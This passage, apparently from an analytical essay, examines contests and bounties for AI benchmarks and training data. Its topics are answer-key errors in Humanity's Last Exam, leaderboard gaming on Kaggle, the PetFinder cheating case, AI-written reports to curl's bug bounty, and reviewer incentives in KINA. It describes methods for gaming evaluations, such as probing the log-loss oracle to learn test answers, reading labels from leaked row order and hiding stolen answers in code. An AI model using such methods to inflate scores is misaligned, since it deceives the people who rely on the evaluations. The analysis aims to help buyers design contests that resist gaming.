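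In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published a much higher figure for the chemistry and biology questions without images. It found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answer keys or their explanations in 29 per cent of them (±3.7 percentage points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists had made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published lists of noble gases on Earth leave it out.

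The organisers then did their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18 per cent. When they counted every question that even one expert objected to, the figure rose to 25 per cent, close to FutureHouse's.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those developers compare on the test. Outside experts judged each question, several AI models attempted it eight times each, and another group of experts made the final decision. Two independent teams then proposed fixes for faulty questions.

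| Audit | Questions examined | Main check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, before release | Two samples of 200 (300 in Phan and colleagues' paper) | Students solved the questions, then discussed errors with authors | 15.4% disagreement |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Experts and AI tools compared answers with the literature | 29% contradicted |
| Organisers, after release | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Several expert reviewers per question | 18% disagreement |
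| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts and repeated attempts by AI models | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The share of wrong keys is lower than the 73 per cent in the last row. Many of the revised questions had a correct key but a faulty explanation, which does not affect a model's score. Others had errors in notation. The experts could neither confirm nor refute the 689 uncertain questions.

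Zhai and colleagues report test scores that allow a better estimate. They give each model's gain on the questions whose wording or key had changed, and its gain on the whole text-only test. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 overall. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26 per cent of the test. The same calculation gives about 26 per cent for four of the other six models with published figures, and 24 and 29 per cent for the remaining two. This estimate still includes questions with faulty wording and leaves out any wrong keys among the uncertain questions.

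Many of the errors were ordinary. A computer science question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The author asked how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical, and gave an answer below 1, citing tiny differences in how computer chips do arithmetic. In theory, the rate is exactly 1. In a medical question, the author attributed a patient's eye paralysis to the wrong part of the brainstem.

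### What wrong keys do to model scores

GPT-4o scored only 2.7 per cent on the finished test and o1 only 8.0 per cent, partly because the organisers had excluded questions that these models could answer. As sweenesm pointed out, a model that wasn't used to filter the questions could be expected to do slightly better even if it was no more capable. GPT-5, released after the test, scored 25.3 per cent.

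In early 2026, Zhai and colleagues tested newer models on the text-only questions before and after their corrections:

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
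| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The corrections raised every model's score but did not reverse the order of any two. Wrong answer keys therefore distorted the ranking of models less than the estimate of how much they knew. They also distorted some of the gaps between models. After the corrections, the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

Wrong answer keys also limit the score that a model can earn by answering correctly. If 15.4 per cent of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 84.6 per cent. A model that scores 40 per cent is answering about 47 per cent of the correctly keyed questions right. As models approach the limit, differences between their scores depend increasingly on which models happen to repeat the experts' mistakes. A score well above the limit would suggest that a model had memorised the keys.

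The test's organisers also reported that models often gave wrong answers while claiming to be nearly certain. Some of this apparent overconfidence came from errors in the answer keys, since a model that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28, where 0 means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In training, wrong keys would reward a model for giving wrong answers.

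### Whether the incentives caused the errors

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive behind the test, which it thought had led people to write "gotcha" questions that confused even their writers and reviewers. This explanation combines two possible causes, the filter and the prizes. The filter would select questions with wrong answer keys even if every writer earned a salary and had no interest in prizes. The prizes might add to the errors by encouraging people to make more attempts, check them less carefully and choose obscure topics.

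The filter could produce errors on this scale with little contribution from the prizes. If 19 per cent of attempts pass and reviewers catch half the wrong keys, the organisers' estimate of 15.4 per cent would require only about 5 per cent of attempts to have wrong keys, and FutureHouse's 29 per cent would require about 8 per cent. Experts who write difficult questions could easily make that many mistakes without any financial temptation.

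Another possible cause is the subject matter. Experts disagree about difficult questions whatever the payment scheme, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* argues that the rates of disagreement are in line with those of other well-known tests. The organisers add that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. But if the errors were concentrated in the hardest material, models should do worse on the corrected questions than on the rest, and they do not. Zhai and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro got about 48 per cent of the unchanged questions right and 49 per cent of the corrected ones, while GPT-5.2 got 40 and 52 per cent. This is consistent with the idea that many of the corrected questions passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were difficult. The evidence is not conclusive, because the unchanged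 questions include the uncertain ones, and the experts who made the corrections had seen the models' answers.

Brief review allowed more errors to survive. In the example with 1,000 submissions, reviewers who caught 90 per cent of the wrong keys would have cut the final share of wrong keys from 15 per cent to about 3 per cent. Weak review does not create wrong keys, but it matters so much here because errors are already common in the questions that the filter passes to reviewers.

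The auditors may also have made mistakes. The organisers say that a reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer others had doubted. Some questions draw on an author's own experiments, which an outsider cannot look up, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options. If the true error rate in chemistry and biology were 18 per cent, FutureHouse would have had to wrongly fault about 13 per cent of the sound questions to reach 29 per cent. That is possible, given how much the organisers' own figure rose when one objection was enough to fault a question. The organisers, however, have an interest in a low figure because they want people to trust their test.

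An experiment could separate these causes. A buyer could ask experts in one field to write questions, randomly assigning some experts to flat payment and others to prizes. In each group, half the experts would have to write questions that pass a filter by making a model answer incorrectly, and half would not. The buyer would randomly choose which questions reviewers had to solve in full. Auditors who did not know which group a question came from would check every attempted question, including those the filter rejected.

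| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Prizes | More wrong keys among all attempts in the prize groups than in the flat-payment groups |
| Model filter | Far more wrong keys among attempts that passed than among all attempts, under either kind of payment |
| Hard subject matter | Many wrong keys even with flat payment and no filter |
| Brief review | Far fewer wrong keys left among the questions that reviewers had to solve |
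| Auditors' mistakes | Auditors often reject planted questions whose answers are certain |

If the organisers kept the text of the 70,000 attempts, they could run part of this test without a new contest by auditing a random sample to see how common wrong answer keys were before the filter. A rate near 5 per cent would suggest that the filter raised the share of wrong keys, while one near 15 per cent would mean that the experts' questions were unreliable from the start. The audit would not show what the prizes contributed, because every entrant competed under the same rules.

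The organisers plan to maintain a version of the test called HLE-Rolling, with regular corrections and new questions. If they screen the new questions with stronger models, they will need stricter review to keep the share of wrong answer keys from rising. Paying a second expert $90 an hour to spend an hour solving each of 2,500 finalist questions would cost $225,000, less than half of the original prize money. A buyer with a smaller budget could start with the questions on which several models agree with one another but not with the key.

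## Effort that raises the score without improving the data

A model filter scores a question by whether a few AI models get it wrong, but the buyer wants a question that is both hard and sound. Whenever a score is only a proxy for what the buyer wants, entrants can game it by raising an entry's score without raising its value to the buyer. An entrant's extra work is not gaming if it would leave the buyer with a better entry even after the scores were thrown away.

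### Gaming, rule-breaking and badly chosen scores

An entrant can break a rule and still improve the result. In 2020 Facebook announced the winners of a $1 million Kaggle contest to build software that detects deepfakes. Synced (2020) reports that the top two teams in the preliminary standings lost their places for using outside data, and that the decision caused an online backlash. The outside data may well have made their detectors better. If it did, the teams were not gaming the contest, even though the organisers judged that they had broken a rule.

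Entrants can also game a contest without breaking its rules. In June 2026 an entrant in a contest to identify aquaculture ponds noticed that the organisers had apparently sorted the data by the correct answer before splitting it. In *Critical Data Leakage*, BigZ (2026) warned the other entrants that anyone could read the answers from the row order and get a perfect score without training a model. Such an entry would be worthless to the organisers even if no rule forbade it.

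Sometimes the buyer is at fault. Suppose a laboratory wants explanations that students can follow but scores them only on accuracy. A chemist who works on accuracy and neglects clarity is doing honest work, and the laboratory gets more accurate explanations. If it also wants clear ones, it needs to include clarity in the score. The chemist would be gaming the score if she discovered that the program checks only the final number and filled the rest of the explanation with padding.

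### Polishing the rows that judges will read

A harder case is a contest that three AI companies ran in April and May 2025 for datasets that teach models to reason. According to Bespoke Labs' *Reasoning datasets competition* (2025), entries needed at least 100 examples, or rows, and judges would assess a sample of 100 rows from each dataset. First prize was $1,500 in computing credits and a $1,500 gift card.

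Suppose an entrant has a program that writes rows worth 60 points each. By hand, she can improve 100 of them to 90 points.

| Entry | Average quality of all rows | Expected score if judges sample at random | Score if judges read the first 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rows, all polished | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10,000 rows, none polished | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10,000 rows, first 100 polished | 60.3 | 60.3 | 90 |

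Suppose judges score a dataset of 10,000 rows by reading only the first 100. A contestant who polishes those rows can raise her score by 30 points while raising the dataset's average quality by only 0.3, so the work is almost pure gaming. Sampling rows at random prevents this, but it gives her a reason to submit only 100 rows, because the same work then earns the full 30 points.

Whether polishing a 100-row entry is gaming depends on what the buyer plans to do with it. The organisers asked for small datasets to demonstrate an idea, offered prizes to help the winners expand them, and judged whether the method could scale. If the entrant explains that she edited the rows by hand, the judges can credit the rows and still mark the method down. If she presents them as the program's own output, the judges will wrongly expect the next 10,000 rows to be equally good, and the polishing will have raised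 the method's score without improving the method. The organisers could prevent this by running each finalist's program again and judging the new rows.

### Public and private leaderboards

Most of the evidence on gaming comes from Kaggle, where entrants usually submit predictions instead of data. They receive test examples without the answers and can submit predictions for the whole set many times. Kaggle uses one part of the set to score a public leaderboard throughout the contest, and the other part to score a private leaderboard, which it reveals at the end and uses to award the prizes. Entrants do not know which examples belong to which part.

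The private part is necessary because repeated submissions can fit the public part by chance. Suppose every answer is yes or no, and an entrant submits 100 sets of random guesses. She can pick the set with the best public score. She can get an even higher public score by reversing every set that scored below 50 per cent, then taking the majority vote of all 100 sets for each answer.

| Examples in the public part | Public score of the best set | Public score of the majority vote | Expected private score of either |
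|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 53% | 50% |

Some scoring formulas reveal much more about the answers. Log-loss, for example, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the entrant gave to the correct answer. With 100 yes-or-no test examples and a prediction of 0.5 for each, the score is 0.693. Changing one prediction to a 0.9 probability of yes lowers the score by about 0.006 if the answer is yes and raises it by about 0.016 if it is no, so the entrant learns the answer. Whitehill's *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* extended this idea to several examples at a time. He achieved a perfect score in the first stage of a cancer-screening contest and ranked fourth of 848 without downloading the training data. Whitehill acknowledged that Kaggle used that stage mainly to show entrants how they were doing.

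A private leaderboard protects the prizes from this kind of gaming, but Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) points out that entrants can still inflate their public scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If entrants had fitted their models to the public part of the test data, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. The study found little sign of this, even in a contest with 35,247 submissions.

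Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private scores was under two percentage points, and either score was about as likely to be the higher one. Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had flaws in their test data. Four had very little test data. One of these had only 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 examples that came from seven people. In the fifth, the organisers had not divided the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples.

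These results do not show that a buyer can safely award prizes on a public leaderboard, because Kaggle's entrants knew that the private scores would decide the prizes and so had little to gain from fitting the public part. A contest judged on 100 rows is also far below the suggested minimum, although the entrant, not the organiser, supplies those rows.

Contests with a model filter have a similar weakness. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time. The question has a 20 per cent chance of passing the filter on one attempt, but if its author submits ten trivially different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 89 per cent. The buyer can get the equivalent of a private leaderboard by testing accepted questions again after the deadline.

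### Whether live rankings increase effort

A public leaderboard also affects how hard people work. It may discourage those who are far behind, or show others that they need to do more to win. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, modelled entrants' effort using data from 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of about $30,000. They estimate that a live leaderboard increases submissions by 21 per cent and the top score by 1.7 per cent. Most of the additional submissions come from the stronger entrants. In about a fifth of the contests, however, they estimate that the leaderboard lowered the top score.

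They also ran an experiment in which they randomly divided 220 students among 44 identical contests. Each lasted ten days and offered a $50 gift card. Half of the contests had a live leaderboard. Those contests received an average of about 39 submissions, compared with 8 in the others, and their average top score was 0.22 instead of 0.16. The students without a leaderboard received no feedback, so part of the difference may come from not knowing their own scores rather than from not seeing their rivals' scores.

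Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, reached a different conclusion. In their theory, a public leaderboard can reduce both effort and the quality of the winning entry when a contest has a fixed end date, and people in their laboratory experiment largely behaved as predicted. The fixed deadline can't explain the disagreement, because the Kaggle and student contests had deadlines too. Lemus and Marshall's estimates suggest that leaderboards help most when submissions are expensive relative to the prize and the strongest entrants' scores vary widely. A buyer whose contest lacks these features has less reason to expect a benefit.

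More submissions may not mean more useful work. Lemus and Marshall treat the number of submissions as a sign of diversity, but a contestant who makes ten more submissions may be trying ten new ideas or ten settings of the same model.

### Stolen answers in the PetFinder contest

A private leaderboard offers no protection if an entrant has the private answers. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, held a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly people would adopt the animals it listed. The winning team scored 0.912 out of 1 and received $10,000. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the test answers, probably by copying them from a website, and hidden them in its program. The team used only some of the answers to keep its score believable.

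Nobody noticed for nine months, until Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had finished sixth, found the answers while helping PetFinder.my use the winning programs. The team had hidden them behind layers of functions with ordinary names. Minixhofer calculated that without them the team would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered most responsible, who apologised and said he had cared about his Kaggle ranking and not the money. A buyer therefore can't prevent cheating just by offering smaller prizes.

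Minixhofer proposed requiring winners to publish their programs. Kaggle's rules required winners to license their programs as open source but not to publish them. DrivenData, another contest platform, withholds prizes until winners document their methods and release their work under an open-source licence. Publication would let rivals search the programs for hidden answers, but PetFinder.my already had the program and still took months to find them. A faster check would be to run each winning program on data collected after the deadline, for which nobody could have stolen the answers.

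### How AI changes the mix of work

An entrant doesn't have to steal anything to score well with little expertise. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which the organiser sees only the scores and entrants divide their time between creative and mechanistic effort. Creative effort draws on the entrant's own expertise and judgment, as when a data scientist realises that a passenger's title, such as "Doctor", is a clue to age and social status. Mechanistic effort is routine work that raises the score without drawing on that expertise, such as trying hundreds of settings for a standard model. An entrant's average score is the sum of what each produces:

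average score = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

Here *a* is creative effort, *b* is mechanistic effort, θ is the entrant's expertise and γ is the capability of AI. Greater expertise makes creative effort more productive, and better AI makes mechanistic effort more productive. Both kinds of effort have diminishing returns.

For example, let creative effort add θ × ln(1 + a) to the score and mechanistic effort add γ × ln(1 + b). A novice has an expertise of 1 and an expert has an expertise of 3. Each works for four hours and divides the time to get the highest score:

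| AI capability | Novice's creative hours | Expert's creative hours | Novice's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 16.1 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

As AI improves, the novice and the expert both score higher but do less creative work. The novice stops doing any when AI capability reaches 5, and the expert stops at 15. Beyond that point their average scores are equal, so their ranking depends on luck rather than expertise. Qiu and colleagues prove that such a point exists in their general model, in which entrants also choose how long to work. They advise organisers to set tasks that reward creative effort more, such as diagnosing a fault in an unfamiliar system.

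The evidence comes from nearly 1,500 programs that entrants in 28 Kaggle contests shared publicly. A language model listed the techniques in each program and classified them as creative or mechanistic. The average program had 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Within the same contest, experts used about 0.4 more creative techniques than other entrants, but a similar number of mechanistic ones. Each additional creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.05 points for each mechanistic one.

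The figures on creative work are rough. A stronger language model confirmed only 63 per cent of the techniques that the first had labelled creative, and the researchers used the stronger model's labels. They defined experts by a Kaggle rank based on votes for a person's shared programs, which is not a direct measure of ability. Only about 3 per cent of entries had public code. The contests took place between 2010 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so they can show that creative and mechanistic work differed when AI was weak, but not what happens when it is strong.

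### The case for steeper prizes

Qiu and colleagues also conclude that steeper prizes reduce gaming. They count one set of prizes as steeper than another only if the gap between every pair of neighbouring ranks is at least as large, so a buyer with a fixed budget can make prizes steeper only by cutting the payment to last place. The contest with prizes of $30,000, $15,000 and $9,000 already pays nothing for last place. Giving the whole $54,000 to the winner would widen the gap between first and second but eliminate the gap between second and third, so the result doesn't show that a winner-take-all contest would reduce gaming. In practice, the result supports spending more on prizes or ending payments that go to everyone who takes part, such as the $50 in computing credits that Bespoke Labs gave every eligible participant.

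The claim also depends on how gaming is measured. Qiu and colleagues show that steeper prizes reduce the share of entrants whose work is purely mechanistic, but total mechanistic effort can still rise. Suppose AI capability is 4 in the example and larger prizes persuade the novice to work four hours instead of two. She goes from two hours of mechanistic work to 3.8 hours of mechanistic work and 0.2 hours of creative work. She no longer counts as purely mechanistic, although 1.8 of her two additional hours are mechanistic.

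She does any creative work only because routine work has diminishing returns. If an AI agent can keep producing variations that each have a new chance of scoring well, those returns may diminish slowly, and a larger prize will mostly lead to more variations. The Kaggle data cannot show whether this happens, because Qiu and colleagues did not compare contests with steeper and flatter prizes.

Their argument also assumes that AI helps only with mechanistic effort. In support, they cite studies from 2023, including one that found GPT-4 still needed people to design systems and break down problems. The recent history of a bounty for software flaws shows that this evidence is out of date.

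### From worthless AI reports to useful ones

The maintainers of curl, an open-source data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay a bounty for reports of security flaws. During 2025 they received a flood of AI-written reports that sounded plausible but were wrong. In an example from LWN, someone claimed to have found a "novel exploit" in how curl handled a web protocol. When the maintainers questioned such reports, they often received an apologetic reply that also seemed to come from a chatbot.

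It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026) reports that threatening to ban people who sent AI slop to curl's bug bounty program did not stop them. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a security vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026). The maintainers ended the bounty that month to remove the incentive for such reports. They still accepted reports but no longer paid for them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

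The worthless reports soon disappeared, but the volume stayed high. In April 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all involved AI, and most were very good. The maintainers confirmed a vulnerability in 15 or 16 per cent of them, a share at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. In a later post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg wrote that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year.

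Finding a new flaw in code that experts have examined for decades requires the kind of diagnosis that Qiu and colleagues call creative, and AI now does much of this work. AI remains poor at judging whether a bug is a security risk and how serious it is. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in May 2026, it listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the maintainers accepted only one. In another post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg notes that human reporters also struggle with these judgments. A buyer therefore can't assume that a task is safe from AI just because it once required an expert.

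Scores will stop revealing expertise sooner than the model predicts if AI does creative work equally well for everyone, but they could remain informative for longer if experts are better at directing AI and checking its work. The curl reports can't show which is happening because Stenberg did not compare experts with novices.

The reports show that work can be valuable even if one can learn little from it about the person who submitted it. A vulnerability is worth fixing whoever or whatever found it. A laboratory buying AI training data, however, gains little from a chemistry question that its own model could have written. If it pays $270 for one, it gets a few cents' worth of computing and perhaps some checking. An entrant who passes off such a question as her own expert work is gaming the contest even if the question is correct.

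### Limiting the flood

Contests have also become more crowded. Liu and colleagues show that competition in Kaggle's Playground Series and in contests on the freelance marketplace Freelancer rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT. The timing does not prove that AI wrote the additional entries, but reviewers have to judge them either way, and even good entries can overwhelm them. By mid-2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was considering shorter hours because he was working more than ever.

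Closing curl's bounty did not reduce the number of reports for long. It may have discouraged people hoping for easy money, but better AI alone could explain the improvement in the reports' quality. Developers of many other open-source projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

A buyer can instead limit how many entries each person submits. DrivenData sets a daily limit and disqualifies anyone who gets around it, whereas Bespoke Labs let people enter as many datasets as they liked. Roelofs and colleagues' results suggest that limits do little to prevent overfitting when the test set is large, but they still save reviewers' time. Limits work only if people can't enter under several names, so the buyer also needs to check identities. That costs money and may deter experts who want to remain anonymous. Shortlisting entrants by past performance also saves time, but excludes newcomers.

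Prime Intellect lets people use AI tools to build task environments for its bounties, but they must understand the original source in depth and be ready to explain anything odd in their code, and "idk Claude did it" is not an accepted answer. The rule makes people responsible for what they submit without requiring the buyer to detect AI-written work, which is difficult. However, they can also ask a model for the explanation, unless the buyer interviews them live.

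A refundable deposit would discourage careless entries more directly. Suppose a bounty pays $500, and the buyer returns a $10 deposit only if an entry meets the standard:

| Entry | Cost to produce | Chance of success | Expected profit without deposit | Expected profit with deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, AI-written | $1 | 1% | $4 | −$5.90 |
| Careful, by an expert | $90 | 50% | $160 | $155 |
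| Good, AI-written | $1 | 15% | $74 | $65.50 |

The deposit makes careless entries unprofitable and costs the expert little, provided she trusts the reviewers to judge her work fairly. It barely affects someone whose AI-written entries succeed as often as the reports to curl. The buyer needs to pay for more reviewers if it can use those entries. If it wants only work that its own models cannot produce, it has to state that requirement in the standard and test for it.

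## Collusion and honest reviewing

Collusion is an agreement among participants that benefits them at the buyer's expense, unlike gaming a score, which an entrant can do alone. Entrants can agree to do less work, and reviewers can agree to approve whatever they receive.

### When entrants can keep an agreement

In the earlier example of two chemists competing for a $3,000 prize, each could expect to clear $1,000 if they agreed to write ordinary sets of questions, but only $500 if both wrote thorough ones. In a single contest, neither has a reason to keep the agreement, because she could clear $2,000 by secretly writing a thorough set. If they expect to compete again, breaking the agreement gains $1,000 once but costs $500 in every later contest, since the other chemist will stop holding back. The agreement can therefore last if they expect to face each other at least twice more. An agreement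 among twenty chemists is far more fragile, because one person who writes a thorough set takes the prize from the other nineteen. Entrants are most likely to collude in small contests that a buyer repeats with the same people, which is a drawback of a shortlist of two.

Several similar practices are not collusion, and they need different remedies. Programmers who team up with the organiser's permission have an agreement, but the buyer has accepted it. An entrant who copies a rival's question harms the buyer, but does so without the rival's agreement. Sabotage harms a rival directly. For example, an entrant who is also a reviewer might mark down a strong entry, which the buyer can prevent by keeping the two roles separate. One person with two accounts can do most of what two colluders can, without trusting anyone else. Identity checks prevent this, but they don't prevent two real people who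 know each other from colluding.

### Scaring off rivals without an agreement

Strong entrants can also reduce competition just by announcing where they will compete. *Money, Glory and Cheap Talk* (Archak, 2010) studied TopCoder's software design contests, which paid the runner-up half the winner's prize. Programmers had two or three days to register for a project, and everyone could see who had registered and their TopCoder ratings. Half of the contests drew at most two submissions, so a single strong rival mattered a great deal.

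If ratings had no effect on the order of registration, the strongest person in a contest of two would register first half the time. In fact, the strongest registered first much more often than chance would predict:

| People registered | Contests | Strongest registered first | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 153 | 92 (60%) | 50% |
| 3 | 130 | 67 (52%) | 33% |
| 4 | 79 | 37 (47%) | 25% |

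Archak also found that, for a given project, the next person to register was rated about half a point lower for each extra point in the highest rating among those already registered. This suggests that good programmers avoided projects that a better one had already claimed, and did not simply check the site more often. Registration was not binding, and the pattern also held among people who lost no bonus by registering and then not taking part. Archak estimates that a 700-point advantage in rating was worth at least $94.50 in a contest with a first prize of $1,000.

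The weaker programmers decided for themselves to go elsewhere, so this is not collusion. It may help buyers as a group, because Archak conjectures that it spreads people across projects, so that fewer projects attract nobody. The buyer of a particular project may still get worse work. Programmers scored about 6 to 8 points higher, out of 100, when their toughest opponent's rating was 1,000 points higher, so a favourite who deters strong rivals has less reason to do her best. A buyer who runs only one contest could hide the list of registrants until the deadline.

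### Why flat pay leads to careless approval

Collusion is a greater risk among reviewers, because a buyer often assigns only two to each item and uses the same people repeatedly. Two experts reviewed each question in KINA, a test of AI models' knowledge, and at first they received a flat rate.

A reviewer on a flat rate earns the same whether she checks each step of an answer or skims it. Approving a question is also less work than rejecting it. KINA's manual, for example, required reviewers to list every logical, factual and formatting fault before returning a question. So two reviewers may approve the same bad question without communicating. Jin and colleagues call this "lazy consensus" and partly blame it for the errors in Humanity's Last Exam, where reviewers could also skip lengthy checks. It is collusion only if the reviewers agree to it, but even without an agreement, the buyer has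 paid for a second review that added nothing.

### A contest between two reviewers

After a pilot of about 1,000 questions, KINA's organisers turned reviewing into a contest. Two reviewers assessed each question without knowing who the other was. Both earned a base payment, and the one with the better review also earned a bonus if her score reached a minimum. The organisers then audited a random 5 to 10 per cent of the approved questions and penalised both reviewers for any flaw the audit found.

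Suppose a careful review takes $20 more of a reviewer's time than a careless one and raises her chance of winning the bonus by 25 percentage points. If the bonus is B, care earns her an extra 0.25B on average. She gains by taking care if this is more than $20, so the bonus must be more than $80. The general condition is:

B > ΔC / Δp

Here ΔC is the extra cost of reviewing carefully, and Δp is how much careful reviewing raises the chance of winning. Δp may depend on whether the other reviewer is careful, so a cautious buyer uses the smaller of its two possible values.

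The bonus has to be much larger if review scores depend heavily on luck. If care raises the chance of winning by only 5 points, the bonus must exceed $400, and if care makes no difference, no bonus is large enough. Reviewers' costs also vary. If the extra cost of care is spread evenly between $0 and $40, an $80 bonus will persuade at least half of them to take care, but the buyer needs $144 to be sure of persuading 90 per cent. KINA could not have afforded bonuses of this size on every question, because the whole test cost about $100,000, or $111 per published question.

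Jin and colleagues prove that their contest leads at least as many reviewers to take care as flat payment does, and that the quality of the resulting reviews is at least as high in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. One set of reviews dominates another if, whatever standard the buyer picks, its reviews are at least as likely to meet it. For example, careful reviews dominate careless ones if careful reviewers have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw in a question and a 50 per cent chance of finding at least two, while careless reviewers have chances of 50 and 10 per cent. A higher average would be a weaker result, because a few superb reviews can raise an average while many others get worse.

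The proof assumes that care improves reviews, that scores reflect quality apart from random error, that reviewers act independently, and that somebody can tell which review is better. Jin and colleagues define a reviewer's score as a weighted sum of marks for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical rigour. If these are the marks that the reviewer gives the question, the bonus goes to the more generous reviewer, which would encourage careless approval, so the contest can work as intended only if someone else marks the reviews.

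### What the minimum bar adds

Without a bar, the organisers would pay a bonus on every question, even if both reviews were poor. Suppose the bonus is $100 and two reviewers who make the same effort are equally likely to win it. Suppose also that the better review clears the bar 90 per cent of the time if both are careful and 30 per cent of the time if both are careless.

| Rule | Each expects if both are careful | After the $20 cost of care | Each expects if both are careless |
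|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | $50 | $30 | $50 |
| Bar | $45 | $25 | $15 |

Two careless reviewers each save $20 and lose nothing if there is no bar. A bar makes each of them lose $30 in expected bonus, so carelessness leaves them $10 worse off on average.

Colluders would still have to trust each other if there were no bar. With the earlier figure of 25 percentage points, a reviewer who secretly reviewed carefully would gain $25 in expected bonus for $20 worth of work. But that one-off profit of $5 is small compared with the $20 that each colluder saves on every question, so a pair who often worked together could easily keep their agreement.

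The bar does not prevent every profitable agreement. One reviewer could check the question carefully and pass her notes to the other, who rewords them. They would clear the bar nearly as often as two careful reviewers and save $20 between them, but the buyer would lose the second independent opinion. KINA makes this harder by hiding reviewers' identities from each other, though in a discipline with few specialists they may be able to guess who the other is. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out collusion among reviewers who meet repeatedly, and that they rely on audits to deter it.

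### How large a penalty an audit needs

Audits can catch pairs who would otherwise get away with collusion, but if audits are rare, the penalty must be severe. Suppose careless approval raises the chance that an approved question is flawed by 30 percentage points. If the organisers audit 10 per cent of approved questions and find every flaw, carelessness adds 3 percentage points to a reviewer's risk of a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $667 to outweigh the $20 she saves. If they audited 5 per cent, it would have to exceed $1,333.

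Most buyers couldn't collect such a fine from a freelancer, but they can stop giving her work. Under KINA's rules, persistently careless reviewers risk permanent removal and the loss of their pay. The prospect of future work can also replace part of the bonus. If a reviewer expects to earn $1,000 from later questions, and one careless review raises her risk of removal by 1 percentage point, that review costs her an average of $10 in future earnings. The bonus then has to cover only the other $10 of effort, so it can fall from $80 to $40.

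KINA audits only approved questions, so a nervous reviewer can protect herself by rejecting anything doubtful. Authors can appeal, which limits the damage, but auditing a sample of rejected questions too would discourage excessive strictness directly.

### Results before and after the change

Jin and colleagues compared the flat-rate pilot with the period after they introduced the contest:

| Measure | Flat payment | Contest and audits |
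|---|---|---|
| Questions that reviewers sent back or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Flaws that one reviewer caught and the other missed | 49% | 32% |
| Approved questions that failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

Jin and colleagues treat the first row as the rate at which reviewers caught flaws, but reviewers who had become too strict would also raise that figure. The drop in audit failures is better evidence, because rejecting questions at random would not produce it. However, the drop may rest on very few cases. An audit of 5 to 10 per cent covers 50 to 100 of every 1,000 approved questions, and 3.4 per cent of those is two or three questions. Jin and colleagues also describe the pilot as having no audit, so the 8.7 per cent presumably comes from a later check, which may have applied different standards.

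Even if the figures are accurate, they do not prove that the contest caused the improvement. The pilot came first, so reviewers had more experience when the bonus began. The mix of reviewers may have changed, and question writers may have learned what the organisers wanted. The organisers introduced the bonus and the audits together, so the audits alone might explain the result. Jin and colleagues call the figures preliminary and the comparison observational, and leave a randomised trial to future work. A buyer could run one by randomly assigning questions to flat pay, flat pay with audits, or the full contest.

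### Scoring reviewers on known answers

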